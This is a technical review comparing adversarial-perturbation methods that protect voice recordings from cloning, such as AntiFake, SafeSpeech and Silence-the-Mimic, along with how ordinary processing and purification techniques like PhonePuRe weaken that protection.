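Silence-the-Mimic had blocked over 95% of clones, as measured with ECAPA-TDNN, on three of the four synthesizers whose encoders were in its ensemble, so it lost a good part of its protection here. AntiFake scored ten points higher, but its PESQ of 1.22 is close to the bottom of the scale, and few people would post a recording that sounds like that. Xu tried only one setting of each method, so it isn't clear which would transfer better at the same sound quality.

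In 2023, Yu and colleagues used the same three encoders and achieved a protection rate of 90.6% on ElevenLabs, with a predicted MOS of 3.46. In 2026, AntiFake protected slightly less well, and the recordings sounded much worse. But Xu used different recordings and verifiers, and didn't first remove the clones that had failed without protection.

That last difference is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a share b of the unprotected clones fails verification, and the same clones still fail after protection. A raw rejection rate r then corresponds to a protection rate of

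(r − b) / (1 − b)

among the clones that had worked. If b is 10%, AntiFake's 81.8% becomes 80%. If b is 50%, it becomes 64%, and Silence-the-Mimic's 71.5% becomes 43%. Xu doesn't report b for ElevenLabs. It may well be low, because Wang and colleagues found that ECAPA-TDNN rejected only 1% of unprotected ElevenLabs clones, although they used a more lenient threshold and joined several recordings into longer references.

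### What a commercial service can show

ElevenLabs is a good test in one respect, because people use services like it to clone voices and the defender can't run its encoder. A low pass rate on ElevenLabs is direct evidence that protection can work on a system the defender knows nothing about.

A test on a commercial cloning service gives only weak evidence about why the protection works. The service may resample the upload, remove noise or pick out the clearest stretch before any encoder receives it. If the clone fails, the perturbation may have fooled the encoder, or the service may have had trouble with a noisy recording. A successful clone may mean that the encoder resisted the perturbation or that an earlier step removed it. Researchers outside the company can't tell which happened, and they can't check whether the service's encoder was derived from one of the public encoders in the ensemble.

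ElevenLabs can also replace its model at any time. The 2023 and 2026 tests may have involved quite different systems, so the lower rate in 2026 doesn't show that protection is weakening. Nobody can repeat the 2023 test. OpenVoice is a less realistic target than ElevenLabs, but anyone can rerun it and compare a perturbation computed on its own encoder with one computed on others.

Several groups have reported strong results for their own methods on commercial services without testing AntiFake alongside them. Wang and colleagues protected recordings with ClearMask, and ECAPA-TDNN then rejected 99.2% of the clones made by ElevenLabs and 98.3% of those made by Play.ht. ClearMask's surrogates were the encoders of AdaIN-VC, AUTOVC and SV2TTS. The results support using several encoders, but two of ClearMask's three stages also change the sound by filtering or style transfer, so the rates don't measure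 the effect of the ensemble alone.

### The same encoders with a louder perturbation

*RoVo* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence of how much loudness matters. The paper compares AntiFake with its own method, also called RoVo, which perturbs the internal representation of a neural audio codec instead of the waveform. The researchers protected ten short clips from each of 109 VCTK speakers and made about 5,000 zero-shot clones with each synthesizer.

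Kim and colleagues computed AntiFake on one encoder at a time and tested it on synthesizers with other encoders, much as Yu and colleagues had done, but got very different results. The table gives the protection rates from Yu and colleagues' tests and the share of all clones rejected in Kim and colleagues' tests.

| Encoder used | Synthesizer tested | Yu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, ECAPA-TDNN | Kim and colleagues, Resemblyzer |
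|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE2E | AdaptVC | 4.8% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| GE2E | YourTTS | 1.2% | 28.5% | 3.2% |
| GE2E | Tortoise | 20.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| H/ASP | AdaptVC | 5.6% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| H/ASP | SV2TTS | 0% | 74.0% | 88.3% |
| H/ASP | Tortoise | 0% | 84.3% | 75.2% |
| AdaIN | SV2TTS | 20.4% | 62.6% | 34.3% |
| AdaIN | YourTTS | 0% | 28.3% | 2.0% |
| AdaIN | Tortoise | 3.2% | 77.9% | 56.4% |

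On average, Yu and colleagues found 6% protection for these pairs, while Kim and colleagues found 67% with ECAPA-TDNN and 55% with Resemblyzer. Clones that would have failed without the perturbation can't explain much of the gap, because Resemblyzer rejected only about 1% of the unprotected clones from SV2TTS, YourTTS and AdaptVC. Excluding those clones would barely change the protection rates measured with Resemblyzer.

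The perturbation's size is a better explanation. Yu and colleagues' recordings had a predicted MOS of about 3.8 with one encoder, while AntiFake's recordings in the RoVo tests scored between 1.86 and 2.26. A louder perturbation can be much stronger than needed to fool its own surrogate, and so disturb other encoders too. It may also make the reference so noisy that any synthesizer would copy the voice poorly.

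In both sets of tests, perturbations computed on other encoders had little effect on YourTTS. With Resemblyzer as the verifier, perturbations computed on GE2E or AdaIN raised the rejection rate for its clones from 0.6% to at most 3.2%, despite the heavy noise. But perturbations computed on YourTTS's own encoder, H/ASP, blocked most clones from the other synthesizers. H/ASP may be harder to fool. Perturbations computed on it also had the lowest predicted MOS, and one strong enough to fool it may be more than strong enough for weaker encoders.

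Kim and colleagues also combined all three encoders and tested the result on Tortoise. They don't report the rejection rates before noise removal, but adding back the drops they report gives about 93% with ECAPA-TDNN and 85% with Resemblyzer. (One of their four ECAPA-TDNN rows gives 83%, probably because of a misprint.) The best single encoder reached 84% and 75%, so combining them seems to help. In Yu and colleagues' ablation, however, the same three encoders protected only 24.6% of Tortoise's clones. The most obvious explanation for this gap is that the perturbations degraded the audio by different amounts, but Kim and colleagues don't report the sound quality of the recordings they protected with the ensemble, so this remains untested.

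### Other zero-shot comparisons

Wang and colleagues report even better results for AntiFake, again with zero-shot cloning. ECAPA-TDNN rejected 99.8% of YourTTS clones and 100% of clones from both DiffVC and AGAIN-VC, a voice-conversion system. Without protection, it rejected 4% to 11%.

YourTTS, DiffVC and AGAIN-VC are all described as unseen, which is true for ClearMask's surrogates but probably not for AntiFake's. AntiFake's full ensemble includes YourTTS's encoder, and Fan and colleagues also count DiffVC as known to AntiFake. AGAIN-VC is therefore probably the only one of the three that tests whether AntiFake transfers to an unseen synthesizer.

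Even the result on AGAIN-VC is hard to attribute to the ensemble. With only ClearMask's frequency filtering, which uses no speaker encoder, ECAPA-TDNN rejected 84.0% of AGAIN-VC's clones and 75.6% of YourTTS's. Ordinary damage to the recording was evidently enough to get most clones rejected in this test, and Wang and colleagues observed that AntiFake's noise covered nearly all of the speech above 4 kHz.

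Zhang and colleagues tested AntiFake on the widest range of newer synthesizers, using it as a baseline for E2E-VGuard. They ran zero-shot cloning on seven systems and measured the average cosine similarity between the clones and the real speaker. AntiFake lowered it from 0.674 to 0.147 on Index-TTS and from 0.555 to 0.193 on XTTS-v2. The weakest result was on Dia-1.6B, where the similarity fell from 0.581 to 0.283. The drops were large on all seven systems, which is strong evidence that AntiFake also works on synthesizers newer than the ones it was built around.

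One reason for caution is that Zhang and colleagues don't say which encoders they ran in AntiFake or whether any of the seven synthesizers shares one of them. Some of these systems also turn the reference audio into tokens, so they don't have as clear a bottleneck as SV2TTS. And an average similarity doesn't show how many clones pass a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, none of ten clones passes if each has a similarity of 0.20, but half pass if five have 0.05 and five have 0.35, even though the average is the same.

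### When the cloner fine-tunes on protected recordings

AntiFake wasn't designed to prevent cloning by fine-tuning, in which a cloner uses a few minutes of someone's speech to train a synthesizer further. The network's weights then encode the voice, and some synthesizers no longer need a reference recording.

In *SafeSpeech*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that methods like AntiFake can't withstand fine-tuning, which their own method is meant to prevent. Their measurements are more favorable to AntiFake than this claim suggests. They fine-tuned five synthesizers on recordings of one speaker from LibriTTS, another collection of audiobook speech, and measured the average similarity of the clones to the real voice. They also tested random noise.

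| Synthesizer | No protection | Random noise | AntiFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 0.604 | 0.472 | 0.254 |
| StyleTTS2 | 0.587 | 0.466 | 0.214 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 0.668 | 0.489 | 0.234 |
| VITS | 0.652 | 0.449 | 0.221 |
| GlowTTS | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.090 |

Zhang and colleagues count a voice as cloned when the similarity exceeds 0.25. AntiFake brought the average below that on four of the five synthesizers. In the later E2E-VGuard tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six synthesizers, four of them new to the comparison. AntiFake lowered the average similarity on these six from 0.64–0.73 to 0.15–0.28.

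The random-noise column suggests that fooling an encoder only partly explains why AntiFake made clones sound less like the speaker. Random noise produced a drop in similarity between a third and nearly half as large as AntiFake's, though the SafeSpeech paper doesn't report whether the two were equally loud. AntiFake also made the clones much harder to understand. The share of words that speech recognition software got wrong rose from 20% without protection to 64% with AntiFake on VITS, and from 31% to 98% on GlowTTS. These synthesizers seem to have learned to reproduce a damaged recording rather than a clear voice belonging to someone else, which was AntiFake's aim.

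### How far the rates can be compared

Averaging all these figures would be a mistake because the tests used different filters and perturbation loudness, and very different verifier thresholds. Fan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used ECAPA-TDNN with a threshold of 0.25. Xu used a threshold of 0.7318 for the same type of verifier, but on a normalised scale. If this is the usual rescaling, (cos + 1)/2, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of 2 × 0.7318 − 1, or about 0.46. A clone with a cosine similarity of 0.35 would then count as successful in the first two tests and as blocked in Xu's.

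Most of these researchers were also promoting a competing method. They didn't necessarily understate AntiFake's protection, and several report very high rates for it. But they had little reason to spend time finding AntiFake's best balance between protection and quality, and a loud, unpleasant baseline makes a quieter method look better. Tuning matters a great deal for AntiFake, which went from blocking 3% of FreeVC's clones to 96% when Xu changed one weight.

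An ensemble's perturbation clearly reduces the number of successful clones on most of the unfamiliar synthesizers that researchers have tried, but the protection seems unreliable. Apart from Yu and colleagues' own test on ElevenLabs, no test has shown AntiFake blocking more than 80% of the clones from a synthesizer outside its ensemble while keeping the recording's predicted MOS at 3 or above. At AntiFake's default settings, roughly 40% of OpenVoice's clones still passed.

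A pass rate of 40% understates the speaker's risk, because a cloner can try more than once. If each of five protected recordings had an independent 40% chance of producing a clone that passes, the chance that at least one clone passes would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Clones of the same person probably tend to pass or fail together, which would lower that figure. But the cloner can also switch synthesizers and keep the most convincing result, and Wang and colleagues assume a determined cloner will.

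## Synthesizers that have no explicit speaker encoder

AntiFake did poorly on OpenVoice because it had optimised against encoders other than OpenVoice's. Many newer synthesizers have no explicit speaker encoder. They take in the reference recording itself, or tokens computed from it, so there is no speaker embedding for a perturbation to change. In 2023, Yu and colleagues named such synthesizers as a future threat to AntiFake.

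### How a voice gets in without an embedding

A codec language model generates speech the way a chatbot generates text, one token after another. An early example is VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers published in 2023. Its tokens come from a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound. The codec turns each short frame of audio into a list of numbers, then replaces that list with the index of the closest entry in a fixed table, called a codebook. One codebook is too coarse, so a second encodes the error left by the first, a third encodes the error left by the second, and so on. VALL-E's codec produces 75 frames a second with eight tokens each, so a three-second reference recording becomes 75 × 3 × 8 = 1,800 tokens.

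To clone a voice, the cloner gives VALL-E the reference's transcript and tokens, along with the new sentence. The model predicts the tokens that should come next, as if the speaker had carried on talking, and the codec turns them into sound. No part of the system is designed specifically to describe the speaker. But people in the training recordings keep the same voice from one second to the next, so the model has to match the voice to predict the continuation well.

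F5-TTS generates speech by filling a gap instead of continuing a sequence. In training, the network receives a mel-spectrogram with most of it hidden and learns to restore the hidden part from the visible part and the text. To clone a voice, it uses the reference recording as the visible part and generates the new sentence in the gap, starting with random noise and refining it in steps until it fits both the text and the reference.

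The system that Jia and colleagues described reduces the reference voice to 256 numbers, so a defender who controls those numbers controls the cloned voice. F5-TTS receives 100 frequency bands about 94 times a second, or roughly 28,000 numbers for a three-second reference, and it can use any of them while generating any sound. This makes the cloned voice much harder to control, because the network may get enough information from a few frames that the perturbation hardly affected.

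### Designs in between

Some synthesizers have a component that works much like a speaker encoder but isn't called one. Tortoise runs the reference clips through a conditioning network and averages the result into a single vector. That network was trained with the rest of the synthesizer, not to tell speakers apart, but a defender can attack its vector in the same way as a speaker encoder's. AntiFake apparently did so, and blocked almost all of Tortoise's clones. Jin and colleagues describe XTTS as based on Tortoise. They describe IndexTTS as inspired by both and as having its own speaker encoder.

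Other systems use tokens and an embedding together. In GPT-SoVITS, a language model continues tokens from the reference, but these mostly represent the words and their rhythm, while a separate embedding gives the decoder the sound of the voice. Xu's Silence-the-Mimic worked well on GPT-SoVITS by attacking the encoder that produces this embedding. Tokens therefore don't defeat an encoder attack unless they carry the sound of the voice. CosyVoice 2 is harder to attack through the encoder because its last stage receives both an embedding and the reference's spectrogram, so part of the voice can bypass the embedding, as it probably does in SeedVC.

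TriAAN-VC has an explicit speaker encoder, but the encoder's output grows with the length of the recording instead of having a fixed size. All three methods in Xu's comparison protected poorly against it, with TitaNet rejecting only about 68% of the clones after Silence-the-Mimic. The defender had full access to the encoder, so poor transfer can't explain this. A longer description of the voice may let more of the real speaker's identity remain after the perturbation, as in F5-TTS, though Xu didn't test that.

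### How a perturbation could still work

A perturbation computed on speaker encoders could still spoil a clone from a system that has none. It could change the codec's tokens, disturb whatever the network uses internally to represent the speaker, or turn the reference into a bad recording.

Converting audio to tokens can magnify a small change or erase it. Suppose a codec encodes a single number using two codebooks, the first containing 0 and 1 and the second containing −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. It would encode 0.45 as 0 plus 0.4. If a perturbation raised the number to 0.55, the codec would encode it as 1 plus −0.4, changing both tokens even though the decoded value only moves from 0.4 to 0.6. A change from 0.05 to 0.08 would leave both tokens the same, so the language model would never receive it. An encoder-targeted perturbation is not designed to push frames across the boundaries between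 tokens, so the token changes it causes are largely accidental. Ordinary background noise causes such changes too, and a model trained on noisy recordings has been trained to handle them.

The network's internal representation of the speaker is a more promising target. A model that imitates voices well has to pick up the properties that distinguish them, and these may be the same properties a speaker encoder uses. AntiFake's ensemble is based on the same hypothesis of shared features, which was already doubtful between different speaker encoders and here would have to extend to a network with a different task.

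A perturbation can affect these synthesizers by degrading the recording, even if they share no features with the encoder it targets. Systems that continue or fill in a recording tend to reproduce its background as well as its voice, so a hissing reference produces a hissing clone. A speaker verifier may then reject the clone because of the hiss. This rejection appears as protection in a table of results, but a cloner may recover the voice by removing the hiss, and a relative on the phone may recognise the voice despite it.

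Experiments could distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could first compare the perturbation with noise of the same loudness and spectrum, such as the time-shuffled perturbations that Yu and colleagues used. If the noise protects just as well, degradation is enough to explain the result. If the perturbation protects better, the experimenter could count how many tokens it changes and then change the same number at random. If the random changes do equal damage, that would suggest the token changes are responsible. F5-TTS allows a simpler test because it doesn't use codec tokens, so they can't explain any advantage the perturbation has over noise on that system.

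The best evidence for shared speaker features would be a clone whose voice shifts toward a chosen target. When AntiFake perturbed speech toward a target speaker of the opposite gender, most of the clones took on the target's gender. If clones from a codec language model did the same, hiss or random token errors would not explain the shift well.

### Attacking the whole synthesizer

A defender can also compute the loss on the synthesized speech, which avoids the question of how the synthesizer takes in the speaker's voice. In SafeSpeech, Zhang and colleagues optimise the perturbation through the generator of a surrogate model, BERT-VITS2. They reason that synthesizers differ in their speaker encoders and other components, but all have a generator that produces the speech.

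SafeSpeech mainly targets fine-tuning and borrows an idea from image classification called unlearnable examples. Training changes a model to reduce its error, so if a perturbation has already made the error small, training changes the model very little. Suppose a model with a single weight of 3 trains on a recording whose true value is 5. The gap is 2, and training moves the weight towards 5. If a perturbation changes the recording's value to 3.2, the gap is only 0.2. The first training step is then a tenth as large, and the weight ends up at 3.2 instead of the real voice's value of 5.

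In general form, the quantity that Zhang and colleagues minimise is

L = Σᵢ Lᵢ[g(text, spec(x + δ)), x, θ]

where g is the generator, spec computes a spectrogram, θ stands for the generator's weights, and each Lᵢ is one of its training losses. The hard part is choosing the losses. BERT-VITS2's generator has eight and the older VITS has five, so using all eight would tie the perturbation to one model. Some are also useless for this purpose. The duration loss, for example, depends only on the text, which the defender can't change. Zhang and colleagues report that optimising all the losses directly gave unsatisfactory results, so they keep a few "pivotal" ones.

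The most important loss in SafeSpeech is the mel reconstruction loss, the difference between the spectrograms of the generated and real speech. Its SPEC version adds a noise-reconstruction loss, which presumably pulls the output towards noise, and a term that compares probability distributions. The full method also includes a loss for how the protected recording sounds. POP, an earlier method from the same group, also uses a synthesizer's training losses.

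AntiFake is meant to make a clone come out as clean speech in someone else's voice, while Zhang and colleagues want the clone to be unusable. They argue that a cloner could use a good clone of the wrong voice to hide their own identity, or look for a new victim who sounds like it. That seems right, but a cloner who wants an anonymous synthetic voice can get one without using a protected recording.

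CloneShield applies a whole-synthesizer loss to zero-shot cloning. In its second stage, Li and colleagues balance two losses, one that keeps the protected recording close to the original and one that keeps the clone far from what the unprotected recording would produce. They compare each loss with its value five steps earlier and give more weight to the one that has fallen less. If one loss is at 90% of its earlier value and the other at 50%, the weights are about 0.60 and 0.40. The protected recordings reached a PESQ of 3.90, far above the roughly 2 that AntiFake scored in most of Xu's tests.

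This loss doesn't require a speaker embedding, so a defender could in principle use it on F5-TTS or VALL-E. But the three synthesizers that Li and colleagues tested all have some form of speaker encoder. A codec language model would also be awkward to attack this way because it picks one token at a time, and a gradient can't pass through a choice between separate tokens without some approximation.

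### Eighteen synthesizers and a noise baseline

Jin and colleagues provide the widest comparison of the two approaches. They protected recordings of 40 LibriTTS speakers, then used the recordings for zero-shot cloning with 18 open-source synthesizers. The one attack on a speaker encoder was Enkidu, which reuses one perturbation across a speaker's recordings. The attacks on a whole synthesizer were POP, SafeSpeech and SPEC, all with BERT-VITS2 as the surrogate. Jin and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the same recordings. They used ECAPA-TDNN to measure the cosine similarity between each clone and a genuine recording of the speaker.

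The table covers the 11 synthesizers that are easiest to classify. Jin and colleagues sort models by how they generate speech, not how they receive the voice, so the grouping is approximate. Lower similarity means better protection, and the standard errors are about 0.01.

| Synthesizer | Source of the voice | Random noise | Enkidu | POP | SafeSpeech | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FishSpeech | Tokens | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
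| MOSS-TTSD | Tokens | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Higgs Audio | Tokens | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| MaskGCT | Tokens | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| VibeVoice | Unquantised codec output | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| F5-TTS | Spectrogram | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| ZipVoice | Spectrogram | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| IndexTTS | Speaker encoder | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
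| XTTS | Speaker encoder | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| OpenVoice | Speaker encoder | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| StyleTTS2 | Style encoder | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Enkidu protected less well than random noise on every synthesizer in the table and on the other seven. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the noise was louder, with an SNR of 6.1 dB against Enkidu's 8.1 dB, or nearly 1.6 times the power. The setup also put SafeSpeech, SPEC and POP at a disadvantage. Jin and colleagues capped every sample of those perturbations at 0.03137 and used the same number as the standard deviation of the noise, so the perturbations could at most match the noise's power.

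SPEC provides the best evidence that optimising a perturbation works better than adding noise. It beat the noise on six of the 11 synthesizers, matched it on three and did worse on two, with about two-thirds of the noise's power. Jin and colleagues conclude that SafeSpeech and SPEC are generally the most effective methods, which is fair, but the margin over noise is small. The tests also leave out fine-tuning, the main threat that SafeSpeech addresses. The argument that the perturbation leaves a model nothing to learn doesn't apply when the cloner does no training.

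The methods with strong results all made the recordings sound too poor to publish. On SpeechMOS, another network that predicts listeners' ratings, the protected recordings scored 1.40 for SPEC, 1.48 for SafeSpeech and 1.52 for Enkidu, against 1.39 for the noise. POP's recordings scored 3.00, but POP hardly reduced the similarity on most synthesizers, with a drop of 0.04 on F5-TTS, Higgs Audio, MaskGCT and IndexTTS.

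POP's strong results on FishSpeech and MOSS-TTSD may be due to a fault in the experiment. Speech recognition got essentially every word of those clones wrong, so the two synthesizers produced no usable speech, even though POP's recordings were the cleanest of the protected ones. Newer models from the same two families, Fish Audio S2 and MOSS-TTS v1.5, cloned voices from POP's recordings with similarities of 0.52 and 0.53.

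### Does the speaker encoder make a difference?

There is little sign that Enkidu did more damage to the systems with a speaker encoder, as it should have if it worked by moving speaker embeddings. It lowered the similarity by between 0.11 and 0.16 on six of the systems without an encoder (all but ZipVoice), and by 0.14 on IndexTTS and 0.11 on StyleTTS2, which have one. Pass rates fell slightly more for the systems with an encoder, by an average of 22 points for those four compared with about 18 points for the same six without one. But OpenVoice and StyleTTS2 passed less than half the time even with clean references, and four synthesizers are too few to draw a conclusion from a difference that small.

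Enkidu is also a weak stand-in for AntiFake. Measured with ECAPA-TDNN, its protected recordings had a similarity of 0.72 to the originals, and recordings with random noise had 0.71. Enkidu's surrogate was a speaker model from SpeechBrain, the library that also supplied ECAPA-TDNN, and was possibly the same model. So the perturbation seems to have moved the embedding no further than random noise did, even on an encoder closely related to its surrogate. If so, tests of Enkidu can't show how a perturbation that does move the embedding would affect a synthesizer that doesn't use one.

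Adding Gaussian noise to the reference cut F5-TTS's similarity from 0.56 to 0.14 and the predicted quality of its clones from 3.99 to 2.56. This degradation is expected in a system that fills in a spectrogram around the reference. The kind of noise matters as well as its power. In another test, with recordings from ten target speakers, Jin and colleagues mixed a second person's voice into the reference at an SNR of 5 dB, slightly louder than the Gaussian noise, and F5-TTS still reached a similarity of 0.54. The Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies, so it probably masks the weak upper part of the speech spectrum, which a second voice mostly doesn't.

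OpenVoice did the opposite. With noisy references, its pass rate fell from 47% to 23%, but the predicted quality of its clones only fell from 4.30 to 4.28. The noise changed the voice without making the clone sound noisy, as expected when the reference can influence the output only through an embedding. Clone quality doesn't separate the two groups, however, because StyleTTS2 also passes the reference through vectors, and the predicted quality of its clones fell from 4.30 to 1.50. Its style vectors presumably describe the recording conditions along with the voice. A clean-sounding clone is therefore decent evidence against plain degradation, but a synthesizer with a bottleneck can still produce a noisy one.

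SPEC's advantage over noise hints at a difference between synthesizers with and without speaker encoders. It was 0.07 on IndexTTS and 0.08 on CosyVoice 2 and GLM-TTS, but at most 0.03 on any system in the table without a speaker encoder. The pattern isn't consistent, since SPEC had no advantage on XTTS or OpenVoice. SPEC doesn't target a speaker encoder, so this hint is more informative about how easily these synthesizers go wrong than about embeddings.

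The most relevant result for AntiFake comes from the E2E-VGuard tests, which included seven zero-shot systems. One of them, Dia-1.6B, is a codec language model that continues tokens from the reference. After AntiFake was applied, Dia-1.6B's clones kept on average about 49% of their original similarity to the speaker, compared with 35% for XTTS-v2 and 22% for Index-TTS. This order is consistent with AntiFake losing some but not all of its effect without a speaker encoder. However, Dia-1.6B is only one codec language model, and we can't tell from the average whether the remaining effect came from shared speaker features or from noise in the reference. The difference matters to the defender because a cloner who hears noise in a recording will probably try to remove it.

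## What ordinary processing and deliberate removal do to the protection

A useful perturbation has to survive both ordinary processing, such as the compression that video platforms apply to uploads, and a cloner's attempts to clean the recording before copying the voice.

### Processing that happens anyway

Every cloning test includes some ordinary processing, because synthesizers prepare the reference recording before copying the voice. AntiFake blocked most of ElevenLabs's clones, so its perturbation still worked after whatever processing that service applies to uploads.

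Lossy compression is probably a harder test. Formats such as MP3, AAC and Opus save space by storing sounds less precisely where louder sounds should mask the errors. Voice Guard and Silence-the-Mimic use the same masking to hide their perturbations, so a codec may well discard part of what they add. Silence-the-Mimic also makes small changes to the audible parts of the speech, which a codec is more likely to keep.

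Neither Yu and colleagues nor Xu tested a lossy codec or an upload to a real platform. Jin and colleagues tested MP3, AAC, Opus and a simulated phone line, but they compressed the finished clones, not the protected references. They found that compression made the clones sound worse, but this doesn't show whether a protected video is still protected after uploading.

### Four simple operations

Yu and colleagues tested AntiFake against four operations that resemble ordinary processing:

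- Quantisation rounds every audio sample to one of a limited set of values.
- Resampling lowers the number of samples per second and then restores it, which loses the highest frequencies.
- Filtering turns down frequencies well above and below the main part of the voice.
- Spectrogram inversion converts the recording to a mel-spectrogram and estimates a new waveform from it.

Rounding mostly preserves a faint perturbation, even one smaller than the gap between allowed values. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart and the perturbation raises every sample by 0.002. About one sample in five then rounds to a value 0.01 higher than it otherwise would, so the average increase is still 0.002. A speaker encoder combines thousands of samples, so most of the intended shift gets through, along with some random rounding noise. Spectrogram inversion also preserves much of the perturbation, because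 many speaker encoders start by computing a mel-spectrogram, and a perturbation that changes their output must show up in it.

AntiFake's protection held up fairly well against all four operations. Filtering weakened it most because it removed more of the perturbation than the others. It also damaged the speech, so the resulting clones sounded blurred and unnatural. None of these clones passed verification, so the weakening presumably appeared in listeners' ratings of the voices. Yu and colleagues conclude that the cloner faces a trade-off, since a filter strong enough to remove the perturbation leaves a poor recording to clone from.

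Fan and colleagues applied the same kinds of operations to AntiFake's recordings in their test with six synthesizers. The table gives average pass rates, so higher numbers mean weaker protection.

| Processing before cloning | ECAPA-TDNN | Resemblyzer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 16.4% |
| Quantisation | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| Resampling | 14.1% | 11.6% |
| Filtering | 19.8% | 13.1% |
| Spectrogram inversion | 15.9% | 10.5% |

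No operation raised either pass rate by more than five points, and three of the four lowered at least one. Processing is unlikely to have made the perturbation stronger, so the lower rates probably come from damage to the voice. Similar damage could hide some successful removal if an operation weakened both the perturbation and the speaker's own features.

Other perturbations are easier to disrupt. When Fan and colleagues protected recordings with AttackVC and cloned them with DiffVC, filtering alone raised ECAPA-TDNN's pass rate from 17.3% to 66.3%.

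Xu ran the four operations on Silence-the-Mimic, with FreeVC as the synthesizer and full access to its encoder. ECAPA-TDNN rejected 98.8% of the clones without processing, 99.6% after quantisation, 96.2% after resampling, 91.6% after filtering and 91.2% after spectrogram inversion. The protection is strong, though some rejections could again be due to damage from the processing. Cloning from unprotected recordings after the same processing would show how many, but Xu doesn't report that comparison.

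### Searching for the speaker's voice

Yu and colleagues also simulated a more patient cloner, who keeps adjusting the protected recording and checking whether the clone improves. This cloner can't compute a gradient as AntiFake does, because that requires the original recording and its embedding, and so has to rely on a verifier's decisions or a listener's opinion after each attempt.

They tried this on 100 samples with a limit of 10,000 iterations each. When the verifier revealed its confidence score, three clones passed, after 7,967, 8,615 and 9,034 iterations. When it only accepted or rejected each clone, none passed. Human feedback also became less reliable during long runs, possibly because people who hear the same clip too many times stop judging it normally. (The paper seems to count a few more samples as partial successes because listeners rated their dissimilarity above 3. On its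 own scale, a higher rating means that the clone sounds less like the victim, so this is probably a slip.)

Yu and colleagues recommend that verification services hide their scores and limit the number of attempts. These are sensible precautions against this kind of search, but they would do much less against a cloner who can clean the recording without feedback from the service.

### Pulling the recording back towards natural speech

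A cloner who lacks the clean original can use generative purification, which relies on a model of what clean speech generally sounds like. This is usually a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from speech. The cloner adds noise to the protected recording to cover the perturbation, and the network then removes the noise in steps. Because the network learned from natural speech, it tends to reconstruct natural speech without the perturbation.

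In simplified form, the noisy recording is

x + δ + σz

where x is the original, δ is the perturbation, z is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. Suppose δ shifts each sample by 0.002 and σ is 0.02. The shift in any one sample is only a tenth of the noise's typical size, so it is very hard to detect. Over a second of audio with 16,000 samples, however, the perturbation adds up to 0.1 × √16,000, or about 12.6 times the noise's typical effect. A detector that knew the exact perturbation could still find it easily. The diffusion model has no such template, and most of the perturbation doesn't resemble the speech it learned to restore.

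The added noise also covers fine details of the voice. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much makes the network replace the speaker's details with generic ones. Fan and colleagues saw the pass rate rise and then fall as they strengthened the purification. They also found that existing purifiers moved different speakers' embeddings closer together and moved each recording's embedding away from that of its clean version. Most of these purifiers were designed for tasks like recognising spoken commands, which don't require such an exact copy of the voice.

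PhonePuRe adds a second network to repair the damage that purification causes. This network trains on pairs of clean recordings and their purified versions. It doesn't need protected speech for training, because clean and protected recordings look similar after the first stage. It also receives the typical spectrum of each speech sound in the sentence, which is a useful guide because a perturbation aimed at the speaker's identity leaves the words mostly intact.

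The next table gives pass rates for AntiFake with no purification, with an existing purifier called AudioPure, and with PhonePuRe. Each cell lists the ECAPA-TDNN figure first and the Resemblyzer figure second.

| Synthesizer | No purification | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 3.4%, 2.9% | 59.7%, 41.7% | 67.2%, 68.9% |
| SV2TTS | 1.9%, 0% | 27.9%, 30.6% | 65.4%, 74.4% |
| Tortoise | 5.9%, 4.2% | 44.1%, 47.5% | 62.7%, 72.5% |
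| DiffVC | 2.9%, 4.0% | 23.1%, 33.1% | 67.3%, 82.3% |
| OpenVoice V2 | 43.3%, 40.5% | 47.1%, 53.4% | 62.5%, 77.6% |
| SeedVC | 33.1%, 45.5% | 36.3%, 64.2% | 70.2%, 80.5% |
| Average | 15.2%, 16.4% | 40.1%, 45.1% | 66.0%, 76.2% |

After PhonePuRe, it makes little difference whether AntiFake had optimised against the synthesizer's encoder. The first four synthesizers were almost fully protected before purification, but their pass rates afterwards were close to those of OpenVoice and SeedVC. Adding more encoders to the ensemble can't help much if the cloner removes the perturbation before any encoder processes the audio.

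Clones that still fail after purification may do so because the purifier damaged the recording, not because the protection survived. Another purifier in the same test, DualPure, lowered AntiFake's average pass rates to 3.7% and 1.1%. Fan and colleagues think this is because DualPure works on a very coarse spectrogram.

AntiFake resisted AudioPure better than older methods did. After AudioPure, average pass rates were 73% and 78% for AttackVC and 66% and 71% for Voice Guard. After PhonePuRe, pass rates for all three methods were between 66% and 86%. Most of PhonePuRe's improvement over AudioPure comes from the repair stage itself, since removing the information about speech sounds lowered AntiFake's average pass rates by only about 3 to 4 points.

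Cleaning also no longer leaves the cloner with poor speech, whereas the filtering that Yu and colleagues tried did. The predicted MOS of the clones was 3.42 with clean references, 3.16 with protected ones and 3.36 after PhonePuRe. In a listening test, 20 people made 800 judgements across all the protection methods. They heard the real speaker in the clones more often after purification, especially with PhonePuRe.

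Fan and colleagues found that, after PhonePuRe, Resemblyzer accepted 85.6% of the clones of male speakers and 79.6% of those of female speakers, averaged over the protection methods. They suggest that women's voices have more high-frequency content, which makes the perturbation harder to separate from the speech. With only nine men and 16 women in the test, the gap could easily come from differences between individuals. The repair stage also worked in a small test on Russian speech, although its training data was English.

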